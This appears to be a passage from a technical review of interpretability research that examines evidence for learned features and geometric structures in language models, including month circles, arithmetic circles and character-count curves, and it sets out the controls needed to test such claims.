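For claims about learned features, a natural null model is a network with the same architecture and no training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four variants:

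- the model's own weights before any training;
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices;
- a control with the trained weights, in which a new random vector replaced a token's embedding each time the token occurred.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe the text that activated each one. The language model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, scores on this task were similar for trained and random networks, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction metrics were often similar too.

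The latents themselves were less alike. Those from random networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Random layers still turn each token's embedding into a distinct vector, so an SAE can pick out the token, and a latent for one word is easy to describe. The control removes the information about which token is present. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

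The description scores also did not reflect differences in SAE quality. In Pythia-1b, SAEs with a dictionary only twice the stream's width and four active latents per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones, but their latents scored about as well. Sparse codes can also arise without training. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors or random noise through an untrained two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct the output with sparser codes than they needed for the input.

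Some earlier comparisons favoured trained networks. Bricken's team found that description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. This fits the larger gap Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse in the input. A rare word often stands for a rare concept, whereas useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

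The disagreement is mostly about the metrics. Heap and colleagues first circulated their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then chose a title that places the fault in the metrics. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their results show that a high average score is possible without a trained model, and the partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* show that it is also possible without a fully trained dictionary.

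### Simplexes and hierarchies

A simplex is a set of points that are all equally far apart, such as the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues reported that the vectors for categories such as mammals, birds and fish form simplexes. They also found right angles between levels of a hierarchy. For example, the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal". This geometry would be useful because a model could change an animal's class without changing whether it is an animal.

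Four random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the distance between any two is √2 to within about 1%. The four therefore form an almost perfect tetrahedron. The tetrahedra in the toy models of superposition were more informative because training had packed four features into three dimensions.

The right angles follow from averaging. Suppose the words for 20 animals have orthogonal vectors of length 1, the "animal" vector a is the average of all 20, and the "mammal" vector m is the average of the 8 that are mammals. Then

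a · m = 8 × (1/20) × (1/8) = 1/20

a · a = 20 × (1/20)² = 1/20

so a · (m − a) = 0. This is true for any 8 of the 20 words, including the first 8 in alphabetical order. With random vectors instead of exactly orthogonal ones, the cosine between a and m − a is typically about 0.015 in size.

The measurements therefore do show simplexes and right angles, but no more than random vectors would produce. Finding them in more models would not help, because random vectors give the same result every time. A better test uses words left out of the average. If the vectors are random, each of the 20 original words has a dot product of about 0.05 with "animal", while a 21st animal has one near 0. A clearly higher value for new animals than for other words would show that animals share a direction. Showing that the model needs the right angles would also require an intervention that changes the angle while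 preserving the information about each animal.

### Circles of days and months

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues described circles of days and months in language models. They concluded from interventions on two open models that the models use these circles to compute. The idea is natural, since a model could find the month six months after August by rotating August's point half a turn around the circle.

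In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. To locate these steps, they trained small subspaces so that copying a subspace's contents from one prompt to another changed the answer as predicted. For example, copying the input month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, copying the inputs worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP block of layer 18. Just after that block, the success rate for the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the rate for the answer reached 100%. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. However, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

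The strongest evidence comes from copying between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February". Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August", made an addition prompt produce 14. More than 60% of these reverse copies gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, and none produced a month. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March but produced different numbers, so this subspace holds the sum rather than the position on the calendar. Even when the model gave the wrong month, copying revealed the correct sum 63% of the time.

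The addition involves circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360n/T degrees, so 4 and 14 coincide when T is 10. Feucht and colleagues found the planes of these circles with probes trained only on ordinary addition, then used them to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted to the intended targets, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times larger than normal, so other parts of the activation probably also represent the sum. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the block's neurons, that write to these planes in all the tasks.

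Planes found on one task also worked on tasks that played no part in the search. This makes it unlikely that the search used routes that the model does not normally use, which is a risk when searching for the best subspace. The earlier interventions by Engels and colleagues may also be compatible with these results. If a researcher moves August's point to October's place on the circle, later layers may decode it as October and produce a matching answer, whatever method they use for the addition.

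The circle of months is real and recurs in many models, but word statistics predict it, and Llama does not appear to use it for addition. It could still have other functions, such as helping later layers turn the sum into a month. There is much better evidence that Llama uses the base-10 circles.

A number representation can also recur across models that do not all use it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of a concept can differ fundamentally in their functional structure. In models trained from scratch on addition, the way the tokenizer divides numbers determines whether circular representations appear. When a sum takes several tokens, the network must compute each token modulo 1,000, and that task favours them.

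*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) complicates the account of Llama's arithmetic. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on offsets of up to 95 months, and the model was right only 36.3% of the time. Fine-tuning it on correct answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. Training it only to arrange the two inputs more neatly on the base-10 circles, with no loss on its answers, raised accuracy to 73.3%. But copying the tidier circles into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, no better than copying a random subspace of the same size. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The circles were a useful training target, but most of the improvement came from other changes the training produced.

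### Curves of character counts

To predict a line break in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to compute how many characters the line already has, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of their variance. A learned dictionary contained ten features for this curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap and widen as the count grows. A linear probe after layer 1 could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, which alone would suggest a single "count" direction.

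Some properties of this curve are weak evidence on their own. Nearby counts occur in similar contexts, so we would expect PCA to produce a smooth curve. The similarities between counts show the same ringing as in the months example. Gurnee and colleagues also produced ringing in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled the rest.

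The evidence that the model uses this structure is much better. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. A more precise intervention used a line of 42 characters where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. When the average activation for 42 was replaced with the average for other counts, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even if only the six-dimensional part was replaced.

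They also found attention heads that compare the count with the line width. In the residual stream, the vectors for equal counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices align each count almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such alignment. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate the remaining space precisely.

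This mechanism depends on the shape of the curve. A single matrix can shift every count by the same amount only if it slides the curve along itself. A rotation by 30 degrees does this for the circle of months, moving each month to the next, but generally no matrix does it for the irregular curves from the simulation. The heads are evidence that the arrangement of points within the subspace matters, as well as the subspace itself.

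The account also led to a successful prediction. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminium prompt drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. Of the few very disruptive ones, most also came from code or served as separators.

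Todd and colleagues found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Three components captured 96.8% of the variance of the averages at layer 5. Erasing them made the line breaks much less accurate, while erasing a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect. Training the model only to match an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while training on the line breaks reduced it to 4.6. As with the months, copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9.

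This failure does not show that the model doesn't use the count, since erasing it was harmful. The original model's count may already be good enough. Training on line breaks helped most when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines, which suggests that many of its errors came from misjudging the line width.

The character-count curve fits all four claims better than the other two cases do. It appears in two model families, in dictionaries of three sizes and in supervised probes, and its shape explains what particular heads do. However, the most detailed evidence comes from a single model whose weights are not public, and the Llama study did not trace the heads.

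### What the curves imply for single directions

Gurnee and colleagues identify two advantages of representing the character count on a curve. If every feature were one direction, the count would instead be a single direction whose strength increases with each character. To keep 150 counts distinguishable, the largest would need a far longer vector than the smallest, and normalisation would then squeeze the large counts together. A curve keeps the lengths similar. It also lets an attention head compare the count with the line width by rotation. With single directions, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and their product has no peak where they match.

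The curve is a compromise that uses about six dimensions, whereas giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150. It can naturally be described as one feature with several dimensions. This is compatible with Olah's broader version of the linear representation hypothesis, because the curve can still be added to other features and scaled as a whole. However, the count is encoded by position on the curve rather than by the feature's strength.

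Steering an activation in a straight line from one value to another can take it through states that the model doesn't normally produce. On the circle of months, for example, the point halfway between January and July is the centre, which doesn't represent any month. Steering along the curve instead takes the activation through the values in between.

A dictionary of single directions can still describe the curve. The ten features, with two or three active at a time, reconstruct it closely, and Gurnee and colleagues discovered the curve through them. Their first attempts, with one-dimensional probes, had failed because they did not yet know which quantities to look for. But the description using features has many more parts and interactions than the one using a curve, and they call this added complexity a "complexity tax". "How many features?" is also a poor question, because the same structure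 is ten features in one description and a single variable in the other.

The ten features were not arbitrary, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although some features split further by line width. It is not known whether other curves behave like this. The line-breaking study began with a quantity that is easy to measure, and curves for variables that nobody has thought to measure would be much harder to recognise.

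### Controls for each claim

Shuffling labels tests whether an apparent order could be luck. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring the starting point and the direction, so random points would put the weekdays in the correct order in about one plane out of 360. If a researcher looks at all ten planes formed by the first five principal components, the chance of finding one rises to about 3%. Twelve months have about 20 million orders, so luck is not a serious explanation. The labels have to be shuffled before any fitting, though, because a linear probe can map twelve linearly independent vectors to any twelve points, including a perfect circle with the months in any order. Such a probe has to be tested on examples it was not fitted to.

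Randomly rotating a set of vectors preserves the lengths and angles within it but destroys its alignment with anything else. A random rotation is therefore useless for testing whether the vectors form a circle, because any rotation preserves the circle. It is a good control for claims about the alignment between two sets, such as character counts and line widths, or feature directions and neuron weights.

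Untrained networks show which patterns come from the architecture and the input. The result depends on which parts are random, because trained embeddings already contain much of the structure of language. In the comparison of J-lens vectors between models, for example, most of the agreement remained when random layers replaced the trained ones. For the circle of months, an untrained network is too easy a test. Its random embeddings would contain no circle, so the trained model would pass even if it had learned only word statistics. A simple word embedding trained on the same text is a better comparison.

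To show that a model uses a pattern, researchers should compare an intervention on that pattern with others of the same size. A random three-dimensional subspace of Llama's 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.07% of an activation's squared length, so erasing it would probably do little harm. A fairer control would erase an equally large component that relates to something else, such as parts of speech. For a substitution, the control would add a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction. These controls matter less when the predicted effect is specific, because a general disturbance is unlikely to change "July" to "June".

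A second method helps most when it does not share the assumptions of the first. An SAE trained with a different random seed still assumes that activations are sparse sums of single directions, so it may divide a circle into arcs as the first did. PCA does not make this assumption, but it produces wave-shaped components from almost any smooth sequence. In the line-breaking study, the attention heads' weight matrices provided a more independent check, because training had fixed them before anyone chose a dictionary or a set of components.
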